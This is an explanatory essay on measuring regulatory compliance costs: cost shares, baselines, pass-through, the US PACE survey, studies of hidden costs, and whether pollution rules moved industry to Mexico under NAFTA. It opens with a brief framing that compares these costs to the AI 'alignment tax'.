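# The size of regulatory compliance costs relative to firms' costs and margins, and how alignment taxes compare

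## What a compliance cost is and how its size is expressed

A compliance cost is what a firm spends or loses because of a rule, beyond what it would have spent or lost anyway. Since the 1970s economists have measured such costs for pollution limits, workplace safety standards, labor law and carbon prices, and have usually found that they come to a few percent of production costs or less. Economists did much of this work to find out whether a firm that bears a cost of this size loses business to rivals who escape the rule. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, traced the American debate to the overlap between two decades of new environmental law and a slide from roughly balanced trade into chronic deficit, which many people suspected the law had helped to cause. Economists call a shift of production, investment or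 trade toward places with weaker rules a relocation effect, or a pollution haven effect when the rules are environmental.

People who study AI ask the same question about alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The "alignment tax" is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to do this work. If the tax exists, developers who skip the work may pull ahead of those who do it.

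### Direct and indirect costs

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) uses "compliance cost" to mean the private cost that a firm or other regulated body incurs to meet an environmental rule. The most obvious part is what the firm spends on buying and installing equipment, on the wages, energy, materials and repairs needed to run it, and on the monitoring and records that prove compliance. The OECD (2014), an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on regulation, lists further items that are easy to forget: the hours staff spend learning what a new rule requires, pension contributions and paid leave on top of wages, a share of rent and management overhead, and fees to outside consultants.

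To express the price of equipment as a yearly cost, analysts divide it by an annuity factor that reflects the life of the equipment and the cost of capital. In the British formula that the OECD reproduces, the factor for t years at a discount rate r is ((1 + r)/r) × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^t). At 7% over ten years, the factor is about 7.5, so a $10 million filter that lasts ten years costs $1.33 million a year. For a firm with annual costs of $92 million, that is 1.4% of costs. Counting the whole price in the year of purchase would raise the share to 10.9% for that year.

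Jaffe and colleagues arranged the costs of environmental regulation in a taxonomy that runs from the most obvious to the most remote:

| Category | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| Government administration | Monitoring, enforcement |
| Private compliance expenditures | Capital, operating costs |
| Other direct costs | Legal and transaction costs, shifted management focus, disrupted production |
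| Negative costs | Cleaner natural inputs, healthier workers, stimulated innovation |
| General equilibrium effects | Product substitution, discouraged investment, slower innovation |
| Transition costs | Unemployment, obsolete capital |
| Social impacts | Lost middle-class jobs, effects on economic security |

A regulated firm bears the compliance expenditures and other direct costs itself. It may also pay more for its inputs because its suppliers are regulated too, and Jaffe and colleagues use "indirect" only for this added input cost. A carmaker that buys steel from a regulated mill has an indirect cost even if no rule applies to the car plant. An estimate of the burden on carmakers should include the higher price of steel, but a total for the whole economy should not add it to the mill's own spending, since that would count the same dollars twice.

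Other writers classify costs differently. Pizer and Kopp (2003), in *Calculating the Costs of Environmental Regulation*, discuss lost operating flexibility and discouraged investment as indirect costs, and many people would include management time and delay there too. For measurement, the label matters less than whether a plant manager could find the cost in the accounts. A manager probably could not find some of the costs Pizer and Kopp describe, such as the time of employees borrowed from other tasks to work on pollution control, or the floor space given over to abatement equipment. Delay is also hard to find in the accounts. If a plant that cost $100 million to build sits idle for a year awaiting a permit, the delay costs its owner $7 million at a 7% cost of capital, but this won't be recorded as a pollution control cost. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that only two of the studies they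 reviewed controlled for differences in regulatory climate, so if litigation and delay are the main deterrents to investment, most of the early literature could have missed their effect.

Some compliance costs are negative, meaning that the firm saves money. A food processor saves when its intake water arrives cleaner, and a rule occasionally leads a firm to adopt a better process. The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that this happens often enough for strict rules to make firms more competitive, but most economists doubted it. Pizer and Kopp, reviewing the dispute, report that such savings do occur but are generally small compared with the cost of the environmental protection itself.

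### The baseline

A compliance cost is the difference between firms' costs under a rule and their costs in the baseline, which EPA (2024) defines as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the rule. Because the baseline never occurs, it has to be estimated. In a simple example from OECD, 1,000 firms that already file a quarterly report, at $200 a report, must now file monthly. Their spending on reports rises from $800,000 to $2.4 million a year, so the new rule costs them $1.6 million a year.

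The cost of pollution control is harder to measure, because nobody knows how much of it a firm would have done anyway. Jaffe and colleagues point out that an unregulated firm might still install some controls to avoid lawsuits, stay on good terms with its neighbors or protect its public image. The cost of a smokestack filter is easy to report because the filter is there only to meet the rule. But a new furnace that emits less and also makes better steel is partly a compliance cost and partly an ordinary investment, and any split between the two is a judgment. The split also depends on timing. By the OECD's reasoning, a rule that requires new machinery adds little to an industry's costs if the industry was about to replace its machinery, but a great deal if it had just done so.

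An error in the baseline can overstate or understate the cost of a rule. A firm overstates it by booking the whole furnace as pollution control, while a regulator understates it by assuming that most firms already meet the standard. The OECD warns that regulators can be tempted to assume this, because the firms that attend government consultations tend to be well run and officials who want a rule adopted have a reason to make it look cheap.

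### How the base changes the number

A cost share is a compliance cost divided by some base, and the choice of base can change the result by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, costs of 92 and profit of 8, and complying with a rule adds 2% to its costs, or 1.84. (Two percent is roughly the average share of production costs that Jaffe and colleagues cite for federal environmental rules across US industry.) Of the firm's costs, 60 goes to purchased materials, energy and services, and 32 to wages. Its value added, which is revenue minus those purchases, is 40, and this covers its wages and profit. A second firm has the same revenue and purchases but pays 37 in wages, so its costs are 97 and its profit is 3. For this firm, 2% of costs is 1.94.

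| Base | Firm with profit of 8 | Firm with profit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Revenue | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Value added | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Wage bill | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Profit | 23% | 65% |

The two firms differ little except in the last row, which shows profit margin (profit as a share of revenue). It is 8% for one firm and 3% for the other. A second rule of the same size would push the low-margin firm into a loss, while the other would keep more than half its profit.

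Published figures seldom express compliance costs as a share of profit. Surveys of US manufacturers usually divide pollution spending by the value of shipments, which is the sales value of what a plant ships in a year, and trade economists often prefer to divide by value added. To screen for harm to small businesses, EPA (2024) has its analysts compare a rule's yearly cost per facility with the facility's yearly revenue. Revenue is popular because it is easy to find and hard to manipulate, but a ratio to revenue doesn't show how small the profit margin was.

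### Pass-through

The profit figures in the table assume that the firm absorbs the whole cost. Usually it can recover some of the cost by raising its prices, and the part it recovers is called the pass-through. If the first firm passes on half of its 1.84 cost, its profit falls by 0.92, or 11.5%. If the low-margin firm passes on half, its profit falls by 32% instead of 65%. These calculations assume that sales volume stays fixed, but a higher price drives some customers away, so the true loss is somewhat larger.

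How much of a compliance cost a firm can pass on depends on how buyers and sellers respond to price. In a competitive market where every seller faces the same rule, the textbook formula for the buyers' share of the cost is S/(S + D), where S is the elasticity of supply (the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%) and D is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall). If S is 2 and D is 1, buyers pay two thirds of the cost. EPA says that firms in competitive markets tend to pass on more than monopolies do, because firms without excess profit must raise prices or close, while a firm with market power has a reason to absorb part of the cost.

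That result holds when the rule covers all competitors. It changes when some rivals are exempt, which is why EPA lists barriers to imports among the factors that determine who pays. If foreign plants can supply as much as buyers want at the old price, a domestic firm that raises its price loses the sale, so pass-through is close to zero and the full 23% or 65% comes out of profit. A cost share measured in an industry sheltered from imports, such as one whose product is too heavy to ship far, is therefore a poor guide to how the same share would affect an exposed industry.

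The effect of a compliance cost on prices also depends on the time span. What a steel mill paid for a filter does not change the cost of making one more ton of steel, so the mill has no immediate reason to raise its price. Over a decade, however, owners who cannot recover such costs stop replacing worn-out plants, which reduces the supply of steel and raises its price.

### When a firm moves

A firm moves when the cost gap between home and the new place, added up over the life of the plant, exceeds the cost of moving plus any other disadvantage of the new place, so lower profit at home is not enough by itself. In symbols, the firm moves if G × A > M + D, where G is the yearly cost gap due to the rules, A is the annuity factor for the life of the plant, M is the cost of moving, and D is the present value of the new place's other disadvantages, such as longer shipping routes or less reliable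 power.

Suppose the firm with costs of 92 could move to a country with no comparable rule. It would save 1.84 a year, which is worth about 21 over a plant life of twenty years, discounted at 7%. If moving costs 15 and the new place is otherwise just as good, the firm moves. If the new place also adds 1 a year in freight, worth about 11 over the same period, the firm stays. If there is no extra freight but the other country has its own rule costing 1.24 a year, the firm would save only 0.60 a year, worth about 7 over twenty years, so it also stays. The decision depends on the difference in compliance costs between the two places rather than their level. A rule that cost 10 at home and 9.40 abroad would give the firm the same reason to move as rules costing 1.84 and 1.24.

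Jaffe and colleagues gave several reasons to think that the real gaps between countries in their period were small. American requirements were generally the strictest in the world, but only slightly stricter than those of other Western industrial democracies. Multinational firms were reluctant to build substandard plants in poorer countries, especially after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Local firms in poorer countries often installed more pollution control than the law required.

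Researchers look for relocation among new plants because existing factories rarely move. The owner of an existing factory would have to abandon buildings and machinery already paid for, so the moving cost M is high. A firm choosing a site for a new factory has nothing to abandon, so M is close to zero and a modest gap can change where it builds. The industries most at risk of relocating are those economists call footloose, which have cheap plants, low transport costs and few ties to a location.

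D can also be negative. Where wages abroad are far lower, the new location is better for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the firm may move with or without it. So if a polluting industry shrinks at home and grows abroad, that alone does not show whether the rules contributed.

### Separating the effect of a rule from everything else

A fixed-effects estimate compares each plant, firm or industry with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between them. Jaffe and colleagues describe work by the economists Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian on whether pollution control costs plants more than they report. When Gray and Shadbegian pooled all their plants and years, each dollar of reported cost was associated with about $1.50 of lost output, which suggested large hidden costs. With fixed effects, the loss was not significantly more than one dollar. The pooled estimate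 was probably higher because badly run plants had both high control costs and low productivity, and it attributed their low productivity to pollution control.

An instrumental-variables estimate uses only the differences in a rule's cost that come from an outside factor that could have affected the outcome only through that cost. Researchers use this method when the supposed effect may be the cause. For instance, an early study of the US chemical industry took high sulfur emissions in a country as a sign of lax rules and found that such countries attracted more investment. Jaffe and colleagues thought it just as likely that the investment had produced the emissions.

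Survivor bias is the error of measuring costs only among the firms, plants or methods that remain after the costliest have dropped out. If nine of ten otherwise identical plants can comply with a rule for 1% of their costs, and the tenth closes because it would need 15%, a survey the following year will show an average of 1%, though the average across all ten would have been 2.4%. Jaffe and colleagues note that typical compliance-cost estimates count a plant that closes because of a rule as a cost of zero.

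## The US survey of pollution abatement costs

Most figures for what American factories spend on pollution control come from one questionnaire, the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey. The Census Bureau mailed it to manufacturing plants every year from 1973 to 1994, except 1987, and twice more later. Each plant reported two main amounts. Capital expenditure was what it paid that year to buy and install abatement equipment. Operating costs covered running the equipment, including wages, energy, materials and contractors, as well as depreciation on equipment bought earlier.

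### What plants had to report

The last round, for 2005, went to about 20,000 of the country's more than 350,000 manufacturing plants. The Census Bureau left out apparel makers and plants with fewer than 20 employees. About 242,000 plants were that small, but Becker and Shadbegian (2007), in *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing*, put their share of manufacturers' environmental spending at only 3%. Plants were legally required to respond, and about three quarters returned the form, which the Census Bureau expected to take eight hours.

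Plants applied two rules to separate abatement from other spending. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* (2006) illustrate both with worked examples. The first rule was to report only spending whose primary purpose was to control pollution. In one example, a plant upgrades a dryer and spends $8 million on the exhaust system: $1.8 million for a device that separates the dried material from the air, $5.2 million for a filter that removes the remaining dust, and $1 million for a stack. The plant would need the separator even without environmental regulations, so it reports only the other $6.2 million.

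The second rule was to report only the extra cost due to abatement. A plant that bought 1,000 tons of low-sulfur coal at $30 a ton, when ordinary coal cost $20, reported the $10,000 difference. A plant that switched to a cleaner material that was also cheaper reported nothing. Plants listed savings from recovered materials or energy separately and did not subtract them from the total.

The Census Bureau also told plants to leave out legal fees, fines, research, interest on money borrowed for equipment, and work by headquarters staff that the company did not bill to the plant. The survey recorded permit fees and site cleanup separately from the operating total. Plants included voluntary abatement, so the total is not strictly a compliance cost.

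### The interrupted series

The Census Bureau dropped the survey after 1994 to save money. EPA then paid for a round covering 1999, but the form was so different that the results are hard to compare with earlier ones. Becker and Shadbegian (2004), in *A Change of PACE*, found that the new form counted only the treatment of pollution as "pollution abatement", put prevention, recycling and disposal elsewhere, and removed depreciation from operating costs. After adjusting for these changes as well as they could, they still found a 27% fall in manufacturers' environmental spending over five years, including an apparent 60% fall in the petroleum industry. They suspected that much of the apparent fall came from vague instructions and light checking of the answers.

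EPA therefore had the survey redesigned before the 2005 round. Engineers and economists visited 18 plants and made their own estimates to compare with the plants' answers. The Census Bureau then sent a pilot version to about 2,000 plants, mostly in industries known for heavy abatement spending. Nearly 13% of those that had replied by October 2005 reported no operating costs for abatement. Some were offices that the Census Bureau had mistaken for power plants, but Becker and Shadbegian concluded that others were not telling the truth.

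The survey's designers also compared answers from 444 pilot plants with the same plants' answers for 1994. After adjusting for inflation, operating costs other than depreciation had fallen by about 21% on average. Spending on contractors had fallen 46%, while spending on wages and energy had risen by more than a quarter. Plants may have changed how they controlled pollution, or managers may have left out contractors' bills because the form didn't prompt them to include them. The designers added reminders and examples before the full survey went out in April 2006.

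Operating costs in the full survey were again lower than in 1994, at $20.7 billion compared with $24.7 billion in 2005 dollars, according to EPA's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*. Capital spending fell from $10.0 billion to $5.9 billion. The White House budget office had approved annual surveys through 2007, but the U.S. Census Bureau lists 2005 as the last survey year, and EPA's page on the survey, updated in 2025, describes no later one. The newest plant-level figures for the United States are therefore more than twenty years old.

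### Shares of shipments and investment

Jaffe and colleagues used the 1991 survey in their review. The table shows their figures alongside shares calculated from the dollar amounts the U.S. Census Bureau published for 2005.

| Industry | Operating costs, % of shipments, 1991 | Same, 2005 | Abatement, % of new capital spending, 1991 | Same, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 0.62 | 0.44 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
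| Paper | 1.27 | 1.10 | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| Chemicals | 1.38 | 0.86 | 12.9 | 7.5 |
| Petroleum and coal products | 1.80 | 0.79 | 24.8 | 15.8 |
| Primary metals | 1.51 | 1.14 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Fabricated metal products | 0.54 | 0.26 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The government changed its industry classification between the two years, so the rows do not match exactly. Abatement costs fell as a share of petroleum shipments partly because the value of those shipments nearly tripled in current dollars as oil prices rose. Refiners' operating costs for abatement barely changed after inflation.

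In 1991 abatement took a much larger share of investment than of shipments. A quarter of the petroleum industry's spending on new plant and equipment went to pollution control, which would have mattered more than the 1.8% to someone deciding whether to build a refinery.

*PACE Survey* (Ross, Gallaher and colleagues, 2004) adds capital and operating spending together and gets an average of 0.9% of shipments for 1990 to 1994. This sum counts some equipment twice, once when the plant buys it and again as depreciation. However, the paper also reports that more than half of the data fields in the 1988 to 1992 files were blank, and that the Census Bureau treated blanks as zeros in its totals. Some blanks were surely true zeros, but any that stood for unreported spending made the published shares too low.

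Some narrow industries also spend a much larger share on abatement than the broad industries that contain them. When Becker and Shadbegian divided manufacturing into 427 narrow industries, using the 1994 data, the median industry spent 0.28% of shipments on operating abatement equipment and the highest spent 5%. In 2005, the ten industries with the highest abatement costs spent an average of about 3% of shipments on abatement, compared with about 16% on labor and 9% on energy, according to the World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)*. Manufacturing as a whole spent less than 0.5% on abatement, 16% on labor and 54% on materials. Such comparisons led many economists to expect that environmental rules would move little industry abroad, since a difference in wages could easily outweigh the whole cost of abatement.

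### Why EPA's totals are higher

EPA's own estimates are several times larger, mostly because they count spending by more than just manufacturers. EPA put the cost of complying with the rules it administers at $125 billion for 1990, or 2.1% of GDP, and expected it to reach 2.6% by 2000. Its total for 1991 was $134 billion, which included city sewage works, garbage collection, drinking water treatment and the cleanup of abandoned toxic sites. Manufacturers in the PACE survey reported $17.9 billion in operating costs and $7.6 billion in capital spending for that year, together less than a fifth of EPA's total.

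The Commerce Department's separate national estimate for 1990 was $94 billion, lower than EPA's mainly because it left out some solid waste disposal. Business accounted for only 61% of that total. Abatement spending by governments made up 23% and by consumers 11%, and the rest was research and the cost of regulating. Commerce's last estimate, for 1994, was $122 billion, or 1.76% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection* (1997).

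The choice of base does not explain why EPA's percentage is higher, because GDP is much larger than total shipments. This is true even though shipments count some goods twice, such as steel that is counted when it leaves the mill and again as part of a finished car. Manufacturers' $25.5 billion in abatement costs was 0.9% of their shipments and 0.4% of GDP.

The average of about 2% of production costs cited earlier for US industry is also an EPA estimate. It includes electric utilities, which burn a lot of coal and whose abatement operating costs the Census Bureau did not collect in 1991. Dividing by costs instead of shipments makes little difference: for a manufacturer with an 8% profit margin, 0.62% of shipments is 0.67% of costs. The treatment of capital matters more. EPA charges 7% a year for the money tied up in equipment, while PACE operating costs include depreciation but no interest.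 A $10 million filter that lasts ten years adds $1 million a year to a plant's PACE operating costs, but the annual cost is about $1.42 million with 7% interest and payments at the end of each year.

### Other countries

The rich countries that competed with American manufacturers spent similar shares of GDP on pollution abatement. In OECD figures for 1990 that Jaffe and colleagues reproduce, the share was 1.6% in West Germany, 1.5% in the United Kingdom, 1.4% in the United States and 1.0% in France. EPA's figure for the United States in the same year was 2.1%. This 0.7-point difference, due to definitions, is larger than the 0.6-point gap between West Germany and France, so comparisons between countries are reliable only within a single source.

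Daniel Meckstroth, chief economist of an American manufacturers' research foundation, compared abatement costs across countries for a later year. The trade site Manufacturing.net summarized his results in *Study: U.S. Manufacturers Paid More For Pollution Control* (2015). He estimated that abatement cost manufacturers 1.2% of value added in the United States and Japan, slightly more in Germany and Korea, 2.2% in Canada and 0.8% in Mexico. He left out China because he considered its data unreliable. The American figure cannot have come from a current survey of plants, since the PACE survey had ended.

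The Mexican figure is the most relevant to relocation. The gap with the United States was 0.4% of value added, or less than 0.2% of shipments if value added is about 44% of shipments, as it was in 2005. But each country's figure is an average over its own mix of industries, so a country with few refineries and steel mills has a low average even if its rules for them are strict.

### Whether reported spending is the true cost

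All the PACE figures depend on plant managers knowing what abatement costs them, and there are several reasons to think managers report too little. Besides the staff time and lost flexibility described earlier, money spent on a scrubber may displace a more productive investment, and rules that are stricter for new plants than for old ones encourage owners to keep inefficient plants running.

But managers may also report costs that are too high. A plant that has to stop production to install a filter can use the stoppage to make other improvements that would have needed a separate shutdown. The manager is unlikely to subtract the savings from avoiding that shutdown from the reported cost of the filter.

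In *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation* (2001), Joshi, Krishnan and Lave used data from 55 steel mills to relate each mill's total costs to its visible environmental costs, meaning those its accounting system classified as environmental. An extra dollar of visible cost was associated with $10 to $11 of extra total cost, so $9 to $10 was hidden in other accounts. They then interviewed corporate managers and plant accountants about how the mills recorded these costs.

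This ratio applies to one additional reported dollar, and the average dollar may come with less hidden cost. If the ratio held for every dollar, it would overturn the usual view of abatement as a small expense. Primary metals producers reported abatement operating costs of 1.5% of shipments in 1991, so their actual costs would be 15%, about as much as manufacturers spend on labor.

Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1998), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, designed a test of whether reported spending is accurate. Ideally, they wrote, one would impose stricter rules on a random group of plants and see whether total costs rose by as much as reported environmental costs. As nobody could run this experiment, they built a statistical model of what each plant spends on everything except abatement. The model predicts this production cost from the plant's output, the prices of its inputs and the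 year, and then adds one more term:

log(PC) = (output, input prices, year, plant) + α × (RC / PC)

Here PC is production cost and RC is reported environmental cost. Because RC is small relative to PC, α is very nearly the dollar change in production cost when RC rises by one dollar. The full cost of a reported dollar is therefore 1 + α. If α is zero, managers report accurately. If it is 0.5, each reported dollar comes with 50 cents of hidden cost, and if it is −1, abatement saves as much as it costs.

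They ran the model both with fixed effects and with all plants and years pooled. The results in the 1999 revision of their paper, restated here as the full cost of one reported dollar, show how much the choice matters:

| Industry | Fixed effects | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Pulp and paper | $0.38 | $0.92 |
| Plastics | $1.38 | $0.87 |
| Petroleum | $1.59 | $2.56 |
| Steel | $0.93 | $2.98 |

For the same steel plants and the same model, the fixed-effects estimate shows no hidden cost, while the pooled estimate shows nearly two dollars. Morgenstern and colleagues preferred the fixed-effects results because a pooled estimate can count the high costs of old or badly run mills as costs of abatement. They noted that earlier studies finding large hidden costs, including the work by Gray and Shadbegian described above, had used pooled estimates.

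Morgenstern and colleagues had another objection to a 1997 study of steel mills by Joshi, Lave and two colleagues, which had put the full cost of each reported dollar of environmental spending at $7 to $12. That study estimated that when a mill's environmental costs rose by 1%, its total costs rose by 0.3%. This means $10 of total cost for each additional environmental dollar at a mill where environmental costs are 3% of the total, and $60 at a mill where they are 0.5%. Morgenstern and colleagues thought it implausible that hidden costs per dollar would be largest at the mills that spend the smallest share on abatement.

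The published version, *The Cost of Environmental Protection* (2001), reported somewhat different estimates. Reported spending was not significantly inaccurate in ten of the eleven industries studied, including all the heavily regulated ones. Averaged over the four most regulated industries, an extra reported dollar raised total costs by 82 cents, with a standard error of 42 cents. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about zero to $1.64. It excludes a ratio of ten to one, but includes both abatement that costs almost nothing and hidden costs of more than 60 cents per reported dollar.

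Fixed effects have their own weakness because they rely on changes within each plant over time, and abatement costs vary far less within plants than between them. If managers fill in the form carelessly, much of the year-to-year change may be noise, which pushes the estimate of α toward zero, the value that indicates accurate reporting. Morgenstern and colleagues replied that because their average estimate was negative, correcting for noise would show more overstatement. But for petroleum and plastics, the estimates in the 1999 revision were positive, so the true hidden costs could be larger than those they found.

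On the whole, the evidence suggests that hidden costs are modest on average. Even if each reported dollar corresponded to $1.64 in total costs, the 1991 share for primary metals would rise only from 1.5% to 2.5% of shipments. However, later research on air quality rules has found productivity losses in regulated plants, and forecasts of what rules will cost have also been wrong in the past.

### Plants that closed

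Neither the survey nor these tests measure the cost of a rule to a plant that shut down because of it. The Census Bureau adds up only what operating plants spent on abatement during the year, so a closed plant contributes zero, which is the source of the survivor bias described earlier. Fixed effects do not remove this bias, because they rely on plants that operate both before and after their abatement costs change.

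Closing a plant to avoid complying with a rule costs the owner something, but less than compliance would have. Suppose a plant earns $2 million a year and a new rule would require $5 million a year in controls. The owner closes it and loses $2 million a year, less whatever the land and machinery bring in when sold. Counting the full $5 million would overstate the loss, because the owner never pays it. Workers who lose their jobs bear a further cost, which is not part of the firm's compliance cost.

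Closures can even make a stricter rule look cheaper. Suppose ten plants each ship $100 million of goods a year, and nine spend $1 million on abatement while the tenth spends $5 million. Together they spend 1.4% of shipments. If a tighter standard closes the tenth plant and raises spending at the others to $1.2 million, the measured share falls to 1.2%. This effect could explain some of the decline in reported shares between 1991 and 2005, though the published totals cannot show how much.

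The figures also leave out plants that are never built. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, argued that the usual engineering estimates of compliance cost ignore how a rule affects entry, investment and market power in industries where fixed costs limit the number of firms. If a rule makes a new plant too expensive to build, existing firms face less competition and can charge more. Customers pay the higher prices, which no plant reports as abatement spending.

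## US trade with Mexico and the argument that small costs move little industry

In 1991 the United States, Mexico and Canada began negotiating the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. American environmental groups feared that US plants would move to Mexico because it enforced pollution rules much less strictly, and that the industries that stayed would demand weaker US rules. They pointed to the maquiladoras, mostly foreign-owned factories that import components duty-free, assemble them and export the product. According to *U.S.-Mexico Trade* (1991), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, Mexico had 12 maquiladoras in 1966 and more than 1,800 by 1990, with over 400,000 workers.

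The United States and Mexico share a border, trade heavily and had very different environmental laws, so any movement of industry to avoid regulation should have been easier to find between them than almost anywhere else.

### Three outcomes across US industries

In *Environmental Impacts of a North American Free Trade Agreement*, Grossman and Krueger (1991) reasoned that if American firms used Mexico to avoid pollution rules, Mexican activity should be greatest in the industries that spend most on abatement at home. They compared abatement operating costs from the 1988 PACE survey with three measures of Mexican activity in 1987.

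The first measure was an industry's imports from Mexico as a share of US shipments. The second was the Mexican value added in goods that entered under a tariff rule for offshore assembly, which charged duty only on the work done abroad. The third was the value added of the maquiladoras. Grossman and Krueger divided the second and third measures by the value added of the matching US industry.

For total imports, their model was:

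imports / shipments = a + b₁ × (human capital share) + b₂ × (physical capital share) + b₃ × (abatement cost / value added) + b₄ × (tariff rate)

To find the capital shares, they split each industry's value added into three parts. They estimated the payment to unskilled labor by multiplying the number of workers by the average income of manufacturing workers who had not finished high school. They counted the rest of the payroll as payment for skill, or human capital, and the rest of value added as the return to physical capital.

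Another version of the analysis included the industry's injury rate. American employers buy insurance to compensate injured workers, and their premiums are roughly proportional to the injury rate, so the rate served as a proxy for a large part of the cost of US worker protection.

| Outcome | Average across industries | Effect of abatement cost | Effect of injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from Mexico, % of US shipments | 0.69 | Positive, not significant | Positive, not significant |
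| Offshore-assembly imports, % of US value added | 0.22 | Negative, significant | Negative, not significant |
| Maquiladora value added, % of US value added | 0.12 | Negative, not significant | Negative, not significant |

Skill and capital mattered most for imports. In industries where human capital's share of value added was ten percentage points higher, the ratio of imports to shipments was 0.52 points lower. The same difference in physical capital's share was associated with a ratio 0.24 points lower. Mexico was selling the United States goods that take a lot of unskilled labor to make.

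Abatement cost averaged 1.38% of value added, and an industry two standard deviations above the mean spent 4.85%. The estimated coefficient on abatement cost, b₃, was 0.014, so the model predicts that the high-cost industry's imports will be higher than those of an industry with average abatement cost by 0.014 × (4.85 − 1.38), or about 0.05 percentage points of US shipments.

This estimate is small but imprecise. The standard error of b₃ was 0.060, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two industries runs from about −0.36 to +0.46 percentage points. Losing 0.46% of its shipments would be minor for an American industry, but the same amount is two thirds of what Mexico sold in the average industry. The result is therefore good evidence that abatement costs moved little of US manufacturing, but much weaker evidence that they had little effect on Mexico's exports.

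The coefficients with the wrong sign are harder to explain. Taken literally, the result for offshore assembly means that costly pollution rules keep assembly work in the United States. Grossman and Krueger suggested that abatement cost might be correlated with something they had left out of the model, and one candidate is how easily an industry can move. A refinery or steel mill pollutes heavily, but its owner cannot easily move one stage of the work across the border, as a maker of clothes or radios can. Ederington, Levinson and Minier later confirmed in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* that the industries with the highest abatement costs are also the least mobile. If leaving out mobility made the estimate for assembly negative, it probably lowered the estimate for total imports too, in which case 0.05 points is too low.

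### After the agreement

Gallagher (2004), in *Economic Integration and the Environment in Mexico*, looked at what happened after trade opened. Pollution-intensive industries made up 30.1% of Mexican manufacturing output in 1988 and 26.5% in 1998. In the United States, their share fell from 17.0% to 14.7%. If much polluting industry had been moving to Mexico, the Mexican share should have risen. Comparing industries, Gallagher also found no significant relationship between US abatement costs and the growth of Mexican exports and output.

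Gallagher's figures for 1994, the first year under NAFTA, complicate this. The Mexican share was 23.1% that year and rose by 3.4 points over the next four years, while the American share slipped from 15.1% to 14.7%. Mexico's severe economic crisis in 1995 could have changed its mix of industries for reasons unrelated to pollution rules, and the share of its manufacturing workers employed in dirty industries kept falling. Still, the whole decline in dirty industries' share of Mexican output came before the agreement.

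Mexico did not close the regulatory gap in these years. Gallagher reports that the government cut plant inspections by more than 40% after NAFTA passed, and that even at their peak, inspections reached only 6% of firms.

### The furniture makers who moved

Some firms did leave the United States at least partly because of pollution rules. In 1988 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area tightened its limits on the solvents in furniture coatings, which evaporate and help form smog. An ordinary wood stain contained about 7 pounds of these solvents per gallon, but the limit from July 1990 was 4 pounds, with stricter limits due in 1994 and 1996. Furniture makers had to switch to reformulated coatings, which delayed production, and they were not sure they could meet the later limits. Across the border in Tijuana, Mexico had set no standard for these emissions.

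GAO telephoned a random sample of furniture makers in the area and estimated that between 11 and 28 wood furniture firms, or 1% to 3% of the total, had moved some or all of their production to Mexico from 1988 through 1990, laying off between 960 and 2,547 workers. Most of the firms that moved had at least 100 employees. The Los Angeles Times' *A Warmer Climate for Furniture Makers* (1990) counted at least 40, but this included firms that had only planned to move.

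GAO asked each firm for its three main reasons for moving. Of those that went to Mexico, 83% named the cost of wages and injury insurance and 78% named the air rules, so at least 61% named both. Furniture workers earned an average of $8.92 an hour in Los Angeles and $0.77 in the maquiladoras. That gap seems large enough to explain the moves, but the new coating limits may explain their timing, since low wages had been drawing factories to the border since the 1960s. A furniture executive told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that some makers of wood furniture found it "virtually impossible to manufacture in Los Angeles" and blamed the air standards. Union representatives saw other motives for the moves.

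Other furniture makers left Los Angeles for other parts of the United States, such as Georgia, Michigan and northern California. GAO's best estimate was that 41 firms did this, compared with 18 that moved to Mexico, but its sample was so small that the number staying in the country could have been anywhere from 3 to 100. These firms escaped the Los Angeles limits without getting wages nearly as low as Mexico's.

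### The small-cost argument

Grossman and Krueger explained their results by pointing out that US rules cost little compared with the other expenses that determine whether a plant is profitable in one country or the other. Many economists have made the same argument, which can be set out in steps:

1. Complying with environmental rules is a small share of most manufacturers' costs.
2. A firm that moves to escape the rules can save at most this share.
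3. Places also differ in wages, productivity, materials, transport and taxes, and these differences are usually much larger.
4. A firm produces where its total cost is lowest.
5. Therefore, escaping the rules will seldom change where a firm produces.

US manufacturers spend about 16% of the value of shipments on labor and less than 0.5% on running abatement equipment (0.44% in 2005). If wages are 3% lower elsewhere and workers there are equally productive, a plant that moves saves 3% of 16%, or 0.48% of the value of shipments. This is more than it would save if it no longer had to pay for abatement at all.

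Labor costs exceed abatement costs by less in the ten industries with the highest abatement costs. These industries spent a similar share of shipments on labor but about 3% on abatement, so wages would have to differ by 19% to match their abatement costs. Wages in rich countries can differ by that much, but not between every pair of places a firm might consider.

Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the research up to 1995 and found that most estimates of how environmental rules affect trade and plant location were small, statistically insignificant or sensitive to how researchers set up their models. They gave five possible reasons. Economists have poor data for comparing how strict rules are in different places. Compliance is a small share of costs in all but the most heavily regulated industries, so differences in labor, energy and material costs matter more. The other three were given earlier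 as reasons for small cost gaps between countries: other rich democracies have similar rules, multinational firms are reluctant to build substandard plants abroad, and local firms in poorer countries control some pollution voluntarily.

Only the point about cost shares supports the argument that small costs move little industry. Poor data can hide an effect of any size, so it is no reason to think the true effect is small. The behavior of other governments and of firms abroad narrows the cost gap between countries, but this does not suggest that the effect would be small if one country adopted a costly rule alone.

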